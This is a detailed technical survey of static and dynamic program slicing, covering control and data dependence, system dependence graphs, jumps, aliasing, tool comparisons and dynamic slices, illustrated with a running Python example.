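For a set to be strongly control-closed, the program must also be either certain to reach a kept line from each of those deleted lines or unable to reach one. Lines 2 and 10 alone are weakly closed, because line 10 is the only kept line that can follow line 2. They are not strongly closed, because the program might stay in the loop between them forever. Adding line 5 makes the set strongly closed.

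Danicic and colleagues prove that if a slice keeps a strongly closed set, each kept line runs exactly as often as in the original. If the set is only weakly closed, a kept line may run more often, because the slice may omit an infinite loop that blocked it in the original. They also prove that each earlier definition of control dependence belongs to either the strong or the weak family. Despite its name, Podgurski and Clarke's *weak* control dependence belongs to the strong family, while the standard definition belongs to the weak one.

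The choice of family depends on the purpose. Ranganath and colleagues suggest that people who slice programs to debug or understand them usually prefer the smaller slices of the standard definition. In security work, or when checking that a system always responds eventually, deleting an endless loop could lead to a false conclusion, so a termination-sensitive definition is safer. *Semantic Correctness of Dependence-Based Slicing for Interprocedural, Possibly Nonterminating Programs* (Masud and Lisper, 2020) extends both kinds of closure to programs with several procedures and proves that the resulting slices are correct.

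The extra generality takes more computing time. Danicic and colleagues' algorithms take time that grows with the cube of the graph's size for weak closure and with its fourth power for strong closure. Masud notes that slicing requires computing these closures repeatedly, which makes them a bottleneck. *Fast Computation of Strong Control Dependencies* (2020) gives an algorithm that computes Ranganath and colleagues' termination-sensitive dependence in time that grows only with the square of the graph's size.

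In programs with `goto` statements, a loop can have two entry points. A condition outside the loop may then decide which of two lines runs first without deciding whether either of them runs, and a relation between two lines cannot express that. Termination-insensitive slicing can handle this case with weak order dependence, which relates a condition to a pair of lines. *An Alternative Characterization of Weak Order Dependence* (Amtoft, Androutsopoulos and colleagues, 2010) shows that if every line can reach every other, one can find this relation with the standard definition by treating one line of the pair as the end of the program. Python has no `goto`, so a question about Python code can leave this case out. The question still needs to specify whether endless loops count, since that determines whether line 10 of the running example is control dependent on line 5.

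## Slicing a single procedure

A slice is meant to behave like the original program at the point of interest. Weiser defined this exactly using a state trajectory, which lists the statements in the order they ran, with the value of every variable just before each one. A projection keeps only the entries for the criterion's statement, and only the values of the criterion's variables in those entries. For an input of 4, line 8 of the example program runs four times, and the projection for (8, {`p`}) is 1, 1, 2, 6. The projection for (10, {`s`}) is the single value 6.

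A slice of a program for a given criterion is then any executable program that meets two conditions:

1. Deleting zero or more statements from the original produces it.
2. Whenever the original halts on an input, the slice also halts on that input and has the same projection.

If the criterion's own statement is deleted, Weiser observes the slice at the next remaining statement. Every program is a slice of itself, so at least one slice always exists, and there are usually many.

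The definition accepts some slices that no programmer would choose. Kumar and Horwitz (2002), in *Better Slicing of Programs with Jumps and Switches*, give this example:

```
x = 2
y = 2
w = x * y
x = 1
y = 3
z = x + y
```

Someone asking where `z` comes from would keep the last three lines. Weiser's definition also allows a slice made of the first two lines and the last, because 2 + 2 equals 1 + 3. Kumar and Horwitz therefore define a slice by which statements affect the criterion. A statement affects the criterion if replacing it with another that reads and sets the same variables could change the values there, on some input for which both versions halt. A jump such as `break` affects the criterion if deleting it could change those values. A slice is correct if it contains every statement that affects the criterion. Changing `x = 2` to `x = 7` never changes `z`, so a slice can leave that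 line out, but it must keep `x = 1`.

### Working backwards through the relevant variables

Weiser's algorithm finds the variables that are relevant just before each line. It starts at the criterion with the criterion's own variables and works backwards through every line that can run directly before. If a line sets a relevant variable, the algorithm replaces that variable with the ones the line reads. All other relevant variables stay relevant. Where a line has two possible successors, the algorithm takes the union of the variables relevant before each successor. It repeats the calculation around loops until nothing changes.

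For the criterion (10, {`s`}), `s` is relevant back to line 2, which sets it without reading anything. Line 7 reads `i` to compute `s`, so `i` is relevant throughout the loop and back to line 4. The middle column of the table shows the result.

| Line | Relevant just before it, following assignments only | Relevant once the conditions count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | none | `n` |
| 3, 4 | `s` | `s`, `n` |
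| 5 to 9 | `s`, `i` | `s`, `i`, `n` |
| 10 | `s` | `s` |
| 11 | none | none |

A line belongs in the slice if it sets a variable that is relevant just after it. This gives lines 2, 4, 7 and 9. The algorithm then adds every condition that has one of these lines between it and its nearest post-dominator. Line 7 lies between lines 6 and 8, and lines 7 and 9 lie between lines 5 and 10, so both conditions join the slice. (Weiser's printed formula for this step contains an error, which Tip corrects.)

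Each new condition gives a criterion made up of its line number and the variables it reads, here (5, {`i`, `n`}) and (6, {`i`}). These make `n` relevant from line 2 onwards, so line 1, which sets `n`, is added to the slice. Another round adds no lines, so the final slice is lines 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9.

Line 10 is missing because it sets no variable and controls no other line, so this algorithm never selects an output statement. Tip describes a remedy by Horwitz and Reps, who treat each `print` as adding text to a hidden variable that holds all the output so far. Line 11 then depends on line 10, although neither uses a value the other computes.

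### Walking backwards through the graph

*The Program Dependence Graph in a Software Development Environment* (Ottenstein and Ottenstein, 1984) replaced these repeated calculations with the reverse walk through the PDG. The table shows each step for line 10 of the running program.

| Line examined | Data dependent on | Control dependent on | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 7 | entry | 2, 7 |
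| 2 | | entry | |
| 7 | 2, 4, 7, 9 | 6 | 4, 6, 9 |
| 4 | | entry | |
| 6 | 4, 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 4, 9 | 5 | |
| 5 | 1, 4, 9 | 5, entry | 1 |
| 1 | | entry | |

The slice is lines 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The walk never reaches lines 3, 8 or 11. Line 8 depends on lines 5 and 9, which are in the slice, but nothing in the slice depends on line 8.

Starting from line 11 instead, the walk goes to lines 3 and 8. Line 8 leads to lines 4, 5 and 9, and line 5 leads to line 1:

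```
1   n = int(input())
3   p = 1
4   i = 1
5   while i <= n:
8       p = p * i
9       i = i + 1
11  print(p)
```

The two slices share lines 1, 4, 5 and 9, which read the input and run the loop.

Each walk takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Building the graph takes longer, but the same graph can be used for every later slice. Binkley and Gallagher put the building time at the square of the number of statements. Weiser's upper bound for computing a single slice is proportional to *n* × *e* log *e*, where *n* is the number of statements and *e* the number of edges in the control flow graph, though Weiser adds that the algorithm ran much faster in practice.

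The walk allows fewer slicing criteria, because it starts from a whole statement and so from all the variables that statement uses or sets. It cannot directly slice on `p` at line 10, because that line does not mention `p`. Tip's solution is to find the definitions of `p` that reach line 10, on lines 3 and 8, and start from those. The result is the product slice without line 11.

The Ottensteins also handled input more carefully. Suppose the example program began with `name = input()`. The sum does not use `name`, so a simple slicer would delete that line, and line 1 would then read the user's name and try to convert it to a number. Their graph represents the input file explicitly, so each read depends on the reads before it, and the slice keeps them.

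### Why no algorithm always finds the smallest slice

A smaller slice is more useful, but Weiser proved that no algorithm can find the smallest one for every program. The proof uses a fragment like this, where `mystery()` stands for any computation that does not involve `x`:

```
x = int(input())
if x > 0:
    mystery()
    x = 1
else:
    x = 2
print(x)
```

With `x` at the last line as the criterion, the smallest slice depends on whether `mystery()` halts. If it does, an input of 5 makes the program print 1, so every slice must contain `x = 1`. If `mystery()` runs forever, the program never reaches `x = 1` and halts only for inputs of 0 or less. A slice has to match the program only on inputs for which the program halts, so the smallest slice leaves out `x = 1`.

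An algorithm that always found the smallest slice would therefore determine whether `mystery()` halts. Since `mystery()` can be any computation, the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. There can also be more than one smallest slice.

An algorithm might still find the smallest slice that data and control flow alone can justify, without knowing what the calculations do. Weiser's algorithm does not always manage that, as this program shows:

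```
a = 5
while more(k):
    if test(c):
        b = a
        x = 1
    else:
        c = b
        y = 2
    k = k + 1
z = x + y
print(z)
```

Assume the other variables have starting values. The walk from `print(z)` reaches `x = 1` and `y = 2`, then the `if` that chooses between them, then `c = b`, `b = a` and finally `a = 5`. But `a` cannot affect `z`. For its value to reach `c`, one pass of the loop must run `b = a` and a later pass must run `c = b`. By then the program has also run `x = 1` and `y = 2`, so `x` stays 1 and `y` stays 2 whatever the `if` chooses afterwards.

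Every link in that chain is a real dependence, yet no influence passes along the whole chain. Weiser expected such cases to be rare in practice, but because of them a dependence trace shows only that one line may affect another. If the walk finds no trace, and the graph contains every dependence, the first line has no effect on the second.

### What a slice preserves

Reps and Yang proved in *The Semantics of Program Slicing* that the graph walk produces correct slices. They worked with a small language that has assignments, `if` statements and `while` loops, but no arrays, procedures or jumps. They first showed that a slice of a dependence graph is always the dependence graph of some program, obtained by keeping the selected lines in their original order and nesting.

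Their Slicing Theorem concerns any starting state on which the original program halts. If the slice starts with the same values for the variables it needs from outside, then:

1. The slice halts too.
2. Every line in the slice computes the same sequence of values as in the original.
3. The final values agree for every variable whose final value is part of the criterion.

This guarantees more than Weiser's definition, which covers only the criterion. For an input of 4, line 9 computes 2, 3, 4 and 5 in both the running program and the slice for the sum, and the condition on line 6 is false, true, false and true in both.

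The theorem covers only starting states on which the original program halts. A slice can leave out an endless loop, as in the `print("done")` example, and so halt where the original runs forever.

Reps and Yang put crashes in the same category. If the example program had the line `q = 100 // n` just before line 10, it would crash on an input of 0 before printing the sum. The slice for the sum would omit that line and print 0.

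Binkley and Gallagher's definition of a slice covers such runs. The slice may reach the criterion more often than the original does, but the values must agree each time the original reaches it. Reps and Yang's theorem does not specify this relationship, as Masud and Lisper note. Their own proof compares the two programs step by step, so it also covers runs that never end.

Reps and Yang also proved that if several slices together make up the whole program, the program halts on every starting state on which all the slices halt. The slices for the sum and the product together contain all eleven lines of the running example, so if both halt for some input, the full program does too.

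### Breaks and other jumps

The simple walk can produce an incorrect slice when a program contains jumps. In the earlier version of the running program, line 7a tests whether `p` exceeds 1000 and line 7b, just before line 8, is a `break`. Walking back from line 10 collects line 7a, because lines 5 and 9 are control dependent on it, and line 7a brings in lines 3 and 8. But the walk never reaches line 7b. The `break` sets no variable, so nothing is data dependent on it, and it has only one successor in the control flow graph, line 10, so nothing is control dependent on it either. The resulting slice keeps the test on line 7a but does nothing when the test succeeds. For an input of 10, it prints 30, while the original prints 20.

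The consequences are worse for the common Python pattern of `while True` with a `break` inside. Without the `break`, the slice runs forever.

Ball and Horwitz (1993) gave a repair and proved it correct for programs with any pattern of jumps. Choi and Ferrante independently found nearly the same repair. Both treat a jump as a condition with two outgoing edges. The first edge goes to the jump's target. The second, which no run ever follows, goes to the line that would run next if the jump were missing. For line 7b, the first edge goes to line 10 and the second to line 8.

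The algorithm uses the extra edges to compute control dependences but ignores them for data dependences, because no run follows those edges and so no value can travel along them. Line 7b, the `break`, now has two successors, lines 8 and 10. Line 8 post-dominates itself but not line 10, so it is control dependent on the `break`. So are lines 9 and 5, which always run after line 8. Tracing dependences back from line 10 now reaches line 9 and, from there, line 7b. The slice contains every line except 11 and prints 20.

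Tip describes an alternative by Agrawal that leaves the graph unchanged and decides afterwards which jumps to restore. It restores a jump if the line the jump leads to in the slice differs from the line that would follow without the jump. Several simpler rules gave wrong slices. For `break`, `continue` and `return`, it is safe to keep every jump that is control dependent on a condition in the slice, though this can keep jumps the slice does not need. This shortcut suits Python, which has no `goto`.

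The repair by Ball and Horwitz can also include too much. Kumar and Horwitz show this with a C `switch` statement, and a Python loop can do the same:

```
while more():
    if a > 0:
        if b > 0:
            return
        break
    work()
```

When `a` is positive, the program leaves the loop without calling `work()`, whatever the value of `b`. But `work()` depends on the `break`, because deleting the `break` could let the program reach `work()`, and the `break` depends on the test of `b`. The slicer follows both dependences, so the slice includes the test and everything that helps compute `b`. Kumar and Horwitz changed both the definition of control dependence and the way the slicer follows it. In most of their experiments this shortened slices by no more than 5%, but some shrank by as much as 35%.

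### Slices that run and slices that only list lines

Weiser required a slice to be a program that runs. Many later researchers required only a set of relevant statements, and Binkley and Gallagher point out that this is often enough for a programmer looking for a bug.

Tip regards the difference as mostly one of presentation when the code has no jumps or procedure calls, since the selected lines already form a program. The syntax may need a few repairs. For example, if a slice keeps an `if` but none of the lines under it, Python needs a `pass` there.

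The difference matters more with jumps. A reader of the faulty slice above would see the test on line 7a and might guess that something happens there, but the slice would print the wrong sum when run. The difference also matters with procedure calls, where a slice may need different arguments at different calls to the same procedure.

The union of two slices from a dependence graph is the slice for both criteria together, as Reps and Yang proved for their small language. De Lucia, Harman and colleagues warn in *Unions of Slices are not Slices* that this does not hold for some other kinds of slice, including dynamic slices.

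### How large slices are

Weiser measured slices of 19 student-written compilers, each with 500 to 900 executable statements. An automatic slicer computed one slice for every output statement, and Weiser merged slices that differed by fewer than 30 statements. This left 185 slices, which contained 44% of their program on average. Any two from the same program shared about half their statements. Unbroken runs of statements averaged about 12 statements, so the slices were scattered but often kept small blocks of code together.

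Merging makes slices larger, and the parts of a compiler depend heavily on one another, so 44% may overstate the size of a typical slice. Binkley, Gold and Harman (2007) used much more data in *An Empirical Study of Static Program Slice Size*, computing every slice of 43 C programs, the largest with 136,000 lines. With their most precise slicer, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. Slices grew by 50% when the slicer did not keep track of which call each procedure had to return to.

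In short programs the share can be much higher. The slices of the running example contain eight and seven of its eleven lines. In Weiser's first trial, slices of a 15-line matrix multiplication routine usually contained all 15 lines, because every line contributed to the one result. This matters when choosing programs for test questions, because a model could correctly answer "every line" without tracing anything.

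A slice containing a third of a large program is too long to read. In *Thin Slicing*, Sridharan, Fink and Bodík (2007) argue that slices get this large mainly because relevance is defined too broadly, rather than because the analysis is imprecise. A thin slice contains only the statements that produce the value of interest, and leaves out those that only determine whether these statements run.

For line 10 of the running program, this means following data dependences alone, which gives lines 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10:

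```
2   s = 0
4   i = 1
7   s = s + i
9   i = i + 1
10  print(s)
```

These lines show where the sum comes from, but they are not a slice in Weiser's sense. When run in this order, they print 1 for every input because the loop that repeats the addition and the test that skips odd numbers are missing.

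## Slicing through calls, pointers and library code

The examples so far have been single procedures that work on numbers. Most real programs spread a computation over many procedures, refer to the same data by several names and call libraries whose code the slicer may not have. Each of these can make a slicer include irrelevant lines or miss relevant ones.

### Returning to the right call

Suppose the programmer writes a procedure for addition and calls it on lines 7 and 9 of the running program:

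```
    def add(a, b):
        return a + b

1   n = int(input())
2   s = 0
3   p = 1
4   i = 1
5   while i <= n:
6       if i % 2 == 0:
7           s = add(s, i)
8       p = p * i
9       i = add(i, 1)
10  print(s)
11  print(p)
```

The output is the same as before. The `i` that line 5 reads comes from line 4 or line 9. Line 9, which calls `add`, runs only if the condition on line 5 is true, and that condition also depends on the `n` from line 1. The correct slice for (5, {`i`}) is therefore lines 1, 4, 5 and 9 and the body of `add`.

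A plain backward walk finds more lines. From line 9 it enters `add` through the returned value, which depends on `a` and `b`. Those parameters get their values from line 7 as well as line 9, so the walk also leaves `add` through line 7 and picks up lines 2 and 6. A value could follow that chain only if the program called `add` on line 7 and returned to line 9. No run does this, and the failure to rule out such paths is called the calling-context problem.

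When Weiser's method for several procedures slices a called procedure, it creates new criteria for every place that calls that procedure, not just the call it came from. Tip describes a second source of error in the method, which treats every variable a call may change as depending on every variable the call uses. If a procedure returns its two arguments unchanged, as in `c, d = pair(a, b)`, Weiser's slice for `d` includes the line that sets `a`, although `d` depends only on `b`.

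Copying each procedure into its callers would keep the calls separate, except when a procedure calls itself. Tip mentions a method that unfolds recursive calls one level at a time until the slice stops growing. Thomas Reps showed that this method's running time can grow exponentially with the length of the program.

### The system dependence graph

Horwitz, Reps and Binkley solved the problem with the system dependence graph (SDG) in *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs* (1990). An SDG contains a PDG for each procedure, with extra nodes for the values passed between them. The call on line 9 gets one node for each argument, `i` and 1, and one for the result assigned to `i`. The procedure `add` has matching nodes for `a`, `b` and its returned value.

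Three kinds of edge connect procedures. Call edges run from a call to the start of the called procedure, parameter-in edges run from arguments to parameters, and parameter-out edges run from returned values to the results at the call.

The SDG also has summary edges within the calling procedure. A summary edge connects an argument to a result of the same call if the argument can affect that result. Line 9 has summary edges from `i` and from 1 to the new `i`, and line 7 has them from `s` and `i` to the new `s`. A slicer can follow these edges past a call without entering the called procedure. If `add` ignored its second argument, that argument would have no summary edge. The SDG avoids the error in the `pair` example in the same way.

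Horwitz and colleagues find the summary edges by slicing each procedure separately, starting from each value it returns, to see which parameters that value depends on. A plain walk through the whole graph cannot find these edges, because it would follow the same impossible routes. If a procedure calls others, the result of slicing it depends on their summary edges, so the method repeats the slicing, adding new edges, until it finds no more. This also works for recursive procedures.

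The slicer then walks backwards through the SDG in two phases:

1. It follows data, control, summary, call and parameter-in edges. This takes it up to callers but never down into a called procedure.
2. Starting from everything it has found, it follows data, control, summary and parameter-out edges. This takes it down into called procedures but never back up.

For (5, {`i`}) the walk goes as follows.

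| Phase | From | Edges followed | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | line 5 | data | lines 1 and 4, and the result of the call on line 9 |
| 1 | result on line 9 | summary | the arguments `i` and 1 on line 9 |
| 1 | line 9 | control | line 5 |
| 2 | result on line 9 | parameter-out | `return a + b` |
| 2 | `return a + b` | data | the parameters `a` and `b` |

The walk stops at the parameters because phase 2 ignores parameter-in edges, so it never reaches line 7.

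Phase 1 matters when the slice starts inside a procedure. Starting from `return a + b`, the slicer follows dependences up to both calls and collects lines 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. All belong in the slice because `add` computes values for both lines 7 and 9.

A slice of this kind may not run as a program, because it can keep different arguments at different calls to the same procedure. Tip describes two remedies. One makes a separate copy of the procedure for each set of arguments kept, so the slice is no longer just the original program with lines deleted. The other restores the missing arguments at every call, along with everything they depend on, which makes the slice larger.

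### What it costs

As with a PDG, the walk is quick and building the graph takes longer, here mainly because of the summary edges. Tip gives upper bounds for the 1990 method and for a faster one that Reps and three colleagues published in 1994:

```
1990:  C × E × K  +  C × S² × K⁴
1994:  P × E × K  +  C × K³
```

*C* is the number of calls in the program and *P* the number of procedures. *S* is the most calls any one procedure contains, *E* the most dependences, and *K* the most inputs. Doubling *K* multiplies the last term by 16 in the 1990 method and by 8 in the 1994 method. In a preliminary trial on programs of 348 to 757 lines, the 1994 method was about six times as fast.

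*K* can be large because Horwitz and colleagues treat global variables as extra parameters. To limit its size, they first work out which variables each procedure, or anything it calls, might read or change, and leave out the nodes for the rest.

*Static Backward Demand-Driven Slicing*, by Lisper, Masud and Khanfar, describes a method for cases where only a few slices are needed. It finds data dependences during slicing instead of building the whole dependence graph. On the paper's test programs, it produced the same slices as the graph method, sometimes in much less time.

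Slicers that keep track of calls produce smaller slices. Krinke (2004) notes in *Context-sensitivity matters, but context does not* that they are sometimes faster than slicers that do not.

### Two names for one location

Two names are aliases if they refer to the same location in memory:

```
a = [0]
b = a
b[0] = 5
print(a[0])
```

This prints 5. The last line depends on the third, even though the third doesn't contain the name `a`. A slicer that only matched names would keep just the first and last lines, and that slice would print 0.

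Pointer analysis works out which objects each name may refer to, and so determines the data dependences in the graph. Horwitz and colleagues extend the definition of data dependence to cover aliases. When `x` and `y` may be aliases, a line that uses `y` depends on a line that defines `x` if some path from the definition to the use redefines neither. An assignment through a third name, `z`, does not remove this dependence even if `z` may also be an alias, because `z` may refer to something else.

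No algorithm can find aliases exactly in every program, or always find the smallest slice, because either would require deciding whether arbitrary code halts. If `a` and `b` start as separate lists and the program calls `mystery()` just before `b = a`, the two names refer to the same list only if `mystery()` halts.

Practical methods therefore overestimate, some more than others:

```
if test():
    c = a
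else:
    c = b
```

Andersen's algorithm records that `c` may refer to either list but still treats `a` and `b` as separate lists. Steensgaard's algorithm merges whatever the two sides of an assignment refer to, so it puts both lists in one group, and a change to `a[0]` seems to affect `b[0]`. But the running time of Steensgaard's algorithm grows almost in proportion to the program's size, while that of Andersen's can grow with the cube of the size.

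Procedures also complicate slicing, because one call may pass the same list under two parameter names and the next may pass separate lists. Horwitz and colleagues suggest either copying the procedure for each pattern of aliases or using one graph that covers all the patterns. Copying gives smaller slices, but the number of copies can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. In one of their examples, the slice from the single graph contains the whole program, while the slice from copying leaves out an assignment and a condition that have no effect.

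### Fields, containers and indirect calls

An assignment to an object with several fields may overwrite only some of them. Tip describes a method by Agrawal, DeMillo and Spafford that distinguishes three cases. If the program sets a whole record and then reads one field, the assignment covers everything read, so the method stops searching for earlier definitions. If the program sets `a[i]` and then reads `a[j]`, the two may overlap, so the method records a dependence and keeps searching. If the program sets one field and then reads the whole record, the method records a dependence and searches further back for definitions of the other fields.

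Containers can hide aliases. After `items.append(x)`, a loop that changes each element of `items` also changes the object `x` refers to. An analyser that does not track objects stored in the list misses this dependence. One that treats the list as a single location finds it, but also assumes that any object taken out could be any object that was put in.

Indirect calls make it unclear which procedure runs. If the program sets `op = add` and later calls `op(s, i)`, the analyser needs pointer analysis to determine what `op` is. But pointer analysis depends on which procedures run, because procedures also pass objects around, so precise tools solve both problems together. Python can also run a procedure without an explicit call, such as when a program reads a property of an object or enters a `with` block. If the analyser misses such a call, every dependence that passes through it will be missing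 from the graph.

### Code the analyser cannot see

Line 1 of the running program calls two library functions, `input` and `int`. If nothing is known about a procedure whose code is unavailable, Horwitz and colleagues assume that each of its outputs depends on all of its inputs. This is safe only if the outputs include everything the procedure can change. For example, the Python call `xs.append(v)` returns `None` but alters `xs`, so `xs` must count as an output. For common library procedures, someone can write the summary edges by hand.

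The callers may also be missing, in which case Horwitz and colleagues assume that any value the procedure returns could affect any value it later receives. Similarly, a test question that shows a single function has to specify whether two list parameters might be the same list, because the reader cannot otherwise tell.

Actual slicers may handle missing code less carefully. In *A Comparative Study of Two Whole Program Slicers for C*, Bent, Atkinson and Griswold (2001) tested CodeSurfer, a commercial slicer based on the SDG, and Sprite, their own faster but less precise research slicer. For `x = f(y)`, where the definition of `f` was missing, Sprite left both the call and `y` out of the slice for `x`. CodeSurfer included them, but it treated a missing function called with the address of `x` as leaving `x` unchanged. Both tools printed a warning on the command line, where someone using the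 graphical interface could easily overlook it. Neither included its own models of the standard C library unless the user added them.

The level of detail in these models also affects slice size. Sprite's model of a typical library function had about six statements, while CodeSurfer's could have 40. When Bent and colleagues gave Sprite the CodeSurfer models, one of its slices shrank from 241 lines to 180.

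### What current tools read and produce

Tools differ in the form of the program they analyse. The table lists five that can provide dependences or slices.

| Tool | Main languages | Form of code | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joern | C, C++, Java, JavaScript, Python | source | a code property graph |
| CodeQL | C, C++, Java, JavaScript, Python | a database built from source | answers to queries about data flow |
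| SVF | C, C++ | LLVM intermediate code | pointer analysis and a graph of value flows |
| WALA | Java | bytecode | an SDG and slices |
| JavaSlicer | Java | source | an SDG and slices |

Joern's code property graph combines a program's syntax tree, control flow graph and PDG. *Utilizing Precise and Complete Code Context to Guide LLM* (2024) adds edges to this graph that match arguments with parameters, like the parameter-in edges of an SDG. *Pre-training by Predicting Program Dependencies for Vulnerability Analysis Tasks* (2024) trains a language model using the dependences in Joern's graph as ground truth, so the model also learns any errors in the graph.

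A tool that slices source code has exact line numbers and can handle programs that don't compile, but it has to work out what each piece of syntax does. Bytecode and intermediate code make many of these operations explicit, but the slice then has to be mapped back to source lines. Compiler optimisation can make this mapping impossible for some lines. In an optimised C version of the running program, no instruction remains for `s = 0`, because the zero becomes one of the inputs to a phi-function. It is therefore better to turn optimisation off when labelling source lines.

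Analyzing a full language precisely takes a lot of time and memory. In 2010, Graf used WALA to build SDGs for Java that distinguished between different calls, fields and objects. Graf's algorithm used up to 90% less time and memory than earlier approaches without losing precision.

*Scalable Language Agnostic Taint Tracking using Explicit Data Dependencies* (2025) compares Joern with CodeQL and Semgrep at taint tracking, which follows untrusted input to sensitive operations. Joern found the most vulnerabilities but raised more false alarms. Its precision was between that of the other two, and CodeQL seemed likely to scale better to very large programs. These results concern security alerts, so they don't measure how many individual dependences each tool gets right.

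Tools also change or disappear. *Semantic Code Graph* (2023) found that JavaPDG, a published tool for extracting Java dependence graphs, was no longer available. It also described Joern as producing PDGs only for C and C++. Joern now also handles Python, and as of 20 October 2026 its latest release was version 4.0.661.

### When tools disagree

Bent and colleagues ran Sprite and CodeSurfer on six C programs of 842 to 14,554 lines and compared 18 slices. Most were similar in size, but some differed enormously.

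| Program and variable | Sprite (lines) | CodeSurfer (lines) | In both (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `compress`, `block_compress` | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| `diff`, `switch_string` | 2,859 | 5 | 5 |
| `ispell`, `cflag` | 1,595 | 9 | 9 |
| `ispell`, `preftype` | 464 | 79 | 79 |
| `ed`, `sflags` | 180 | 2,214 | 168 |

In `diff`, Sprite's default settings did not distinguish between different calls. With full tracking of calls, its slice fell from 2,859 lines to 5. For `preftype`, Sprite's slice fell from 464 lines to 80 with both call tracking and CodeSurfer's library models, but either change alone left more than 260 lines.

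In `ed`, CodeSurfer was the tool that included too much code. The variable `sflags` gets its value in one branch of a `switch` statement. An earlier branch tests the result of a function call, returns if the test succeeds, and otherwise reaches a `break`. Neither outcome can lead to the line that sets `sflags`, but CodeSurfer recorded a control dependence on the test and followed it into the called function. Kumar and Horwitz describe similar false dependences that pass through a `break`. When Bent and colleagues removed the `return` statements from the `switch`, the slice fell to about 200 lines.

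Neither tool handled calls that end the whole program, so both could miss the control dependences that Sinha and colleagues describe.

More recent work shows that a tool can miss many calls in Python. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) used Joern's call graph to work out which functions could run in two command-line programs, and then ran the programs. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the graph had a route to only 11 of 134 functions, but 113 of the other 123 ran. In the other program, Sublist3r, the graph had no route to 24 functions, but 19 of those ran.

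Most of the missing calls were indirect, including 16 calls from `with` blocks, 13 property reads and 18 method calls on stored objects in asciinema. One missing call can disconnect everything below it in the graph, and adding four missing calls connected 50 of the 113 functions. The pair chose these programs because Joern's results differed from a call graph that other researchers had built by hand, so the error rates are probably higher than for typical Python code.

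Different versions of the same tool can also disagree. For asciinema, Joern 4.0.569 gave 406 call edges and version 4.0.661 gave 310, although both missed the same functions.

### Choosing a tool

For Java programs that compile, WALA is a good starting point because it provides SDGs and reads bytecode, in which every method call is explicit. For C and C++ programs that compile, SVF offers detailed pointer analysis. Joern is more practical for fragments that don't compile, or for projects that need one graph format across several languages. CodeQL suits questions about how data travels through a large project, but users have to write queries to get slices.

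No tool in the table is reliable enough on its own for Python programs with many indirect calls. For a single Python function that uses only numbers, the equations and graph walks of the earlier sections are enough and can be programmed directly. For larger programs, Joern's graph needs checking against actual runs.

Comparing two tools helps to find errors, but both can be wrong even when they agree. In asciinema, the hand-built graph also had no route to 66 of the 123 functions that Joern's graph missed, though 57 of those 66 ran. Because such tools can disagree or miss the same functions, benchmark builders have reason not to rely on them alone. Running the program can reveal a dependence that a static tool missed, but a dependence absent from one run may still occur on another input.

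## Finding the dependences of a single run

A programmer debugging a program usually has one input on which it fails and wants to know what happened on that input. Dynamic slicing works this out from a record of the run. The record shows which branches the program took, so the slicer can ignore the others.

### Recording the run and walking back

The slicer records each line as it executes, and each execution of a line counts as one step. It links every variable that a step reads to the step that last set it, and links the step itself to the test that let it run. This is the record of the running program for an input of 1:

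| Step | Line | Values read, and the steps that set them | Test that let it run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 2 | | |
| 3 | 3 | | |
| 4 | 4 | | |
| 5 | 5 | `i` from step 4, `n` from step 1 | |
| 6 | 6 | `i` from step 4 | step 5 |
| 7 | 8 | `p` from step 3, `i` from step 4 | step 5 |
| 8 | 9 | `i` from step 4 | step 5 |
| 9 | 5 | `i` from step 8, `n` from step 1 | step 5 |
| 10 | 10 | `s` from step 2 | |
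| 11 | 11 | `p` from step 7 | |

Static analysis gives line 10 two possible sources for `s`, lines 2 and 7. In this run the only source is step 2, which reads nothing and depends on no test. The walk ends there, so the slice for the printed sum is lines 2 and 10.

For an input of 3, the program takes 20 steps and prints 2. Line 10 reads the `s` that line 7 set in the second pass. Line 7 used the 0 from line 2 and the `i` that line 9 set in the first pass, and it ran because the test on line 6 was true. Line 6 ran because of line 5, which reads `n` from line 1 and, in the first pass, `i` from line 4. The slice is lines 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10, the same eight lines as the static slice. Only nine of the 20 steps belong to it, none of them from the third pass.

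The record also contains the value of every array index, which static analysis often cannot work out. *Dynamic Program Slicing* (Korel and Laski, 1988) therefore treats each array element as a separate variable. In its example, a sorting program of 15 instructions is run on the numbers 2 and 4, which are already in order. The dynamic slice for the second element contains only the instructions that read and print the array, while the static slice for the array is the whole program.

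### Two definitions of a dynamic slice

Korel and Laski, like Weiser, define a slice as a runnable program made by deleting statements from the original. Korel and Laski's slice has to behave like the original only on the chosen input, up to the point of interest. The remaining statements must run in the same order and the same number of times as before, and the chosen variables must have the same values at that point.

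Agrawal and Horgan (1990), in a paper also called *Dynamic Program Slicing*, drop the requirement that the slice run. Their slice is the set of lines that the walk through the steps reaches. They argue that someone debugging a program needs to know which statements affected one wrong value, and doesn't need to run them separately.

Both definitions give the slices above for the printed sum, but they differ on the printed product when the input is 1. The walk from step 11 reaches step 7, then steps 3, 4 and 5, then step 1, so Agrawal and Horgan's slice is lines 1, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 11. It leaves out line 9 because only the last loop test read the value that line 9 set. Without line 9, the slice would loop forever if run.

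Korel and Laski avoid this by adding a rule that if one execution of a line is in the slice, all its other executions are too. Steps 5 and 9 both execute line 5, so the rule adds step 9. Step 9 depends on step 8, which executes line 9, so line 9 is added too. The slice now terminates. Tip notes that Korel and Laski do not prove that the rule is always enough.

The rule can also add lines that had no effect on the value:

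```
for v in [-4, 3]:
    if v < 0:
        y = f(v)
    else:
        y = g(v)
    z = h(y)
print(z)
```

The printed value comes from the second pass, which called `g`. Agrawal and Horgan's slice leaves out `y = f(v)`, but Korel and Laski's keeps it because `z = h(y)` also ran in the first pass and used that `y`. A slice that has to run needs the line, since Python would otherwise stop in the first pass with `y` undefined, but the line distracts someone trying to find out why the printed value is wrong.

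Agrawal and Horgan also tried two methods that reuse the static PDG and need less computation. One keeps only the lines that ran, and the other keeps only the dependences that occurred. The second gives the same slices as Korel and Laski's method. Neither can leave line 9 out of the product's slice, because the PDG has a single node for both executions of line 5.

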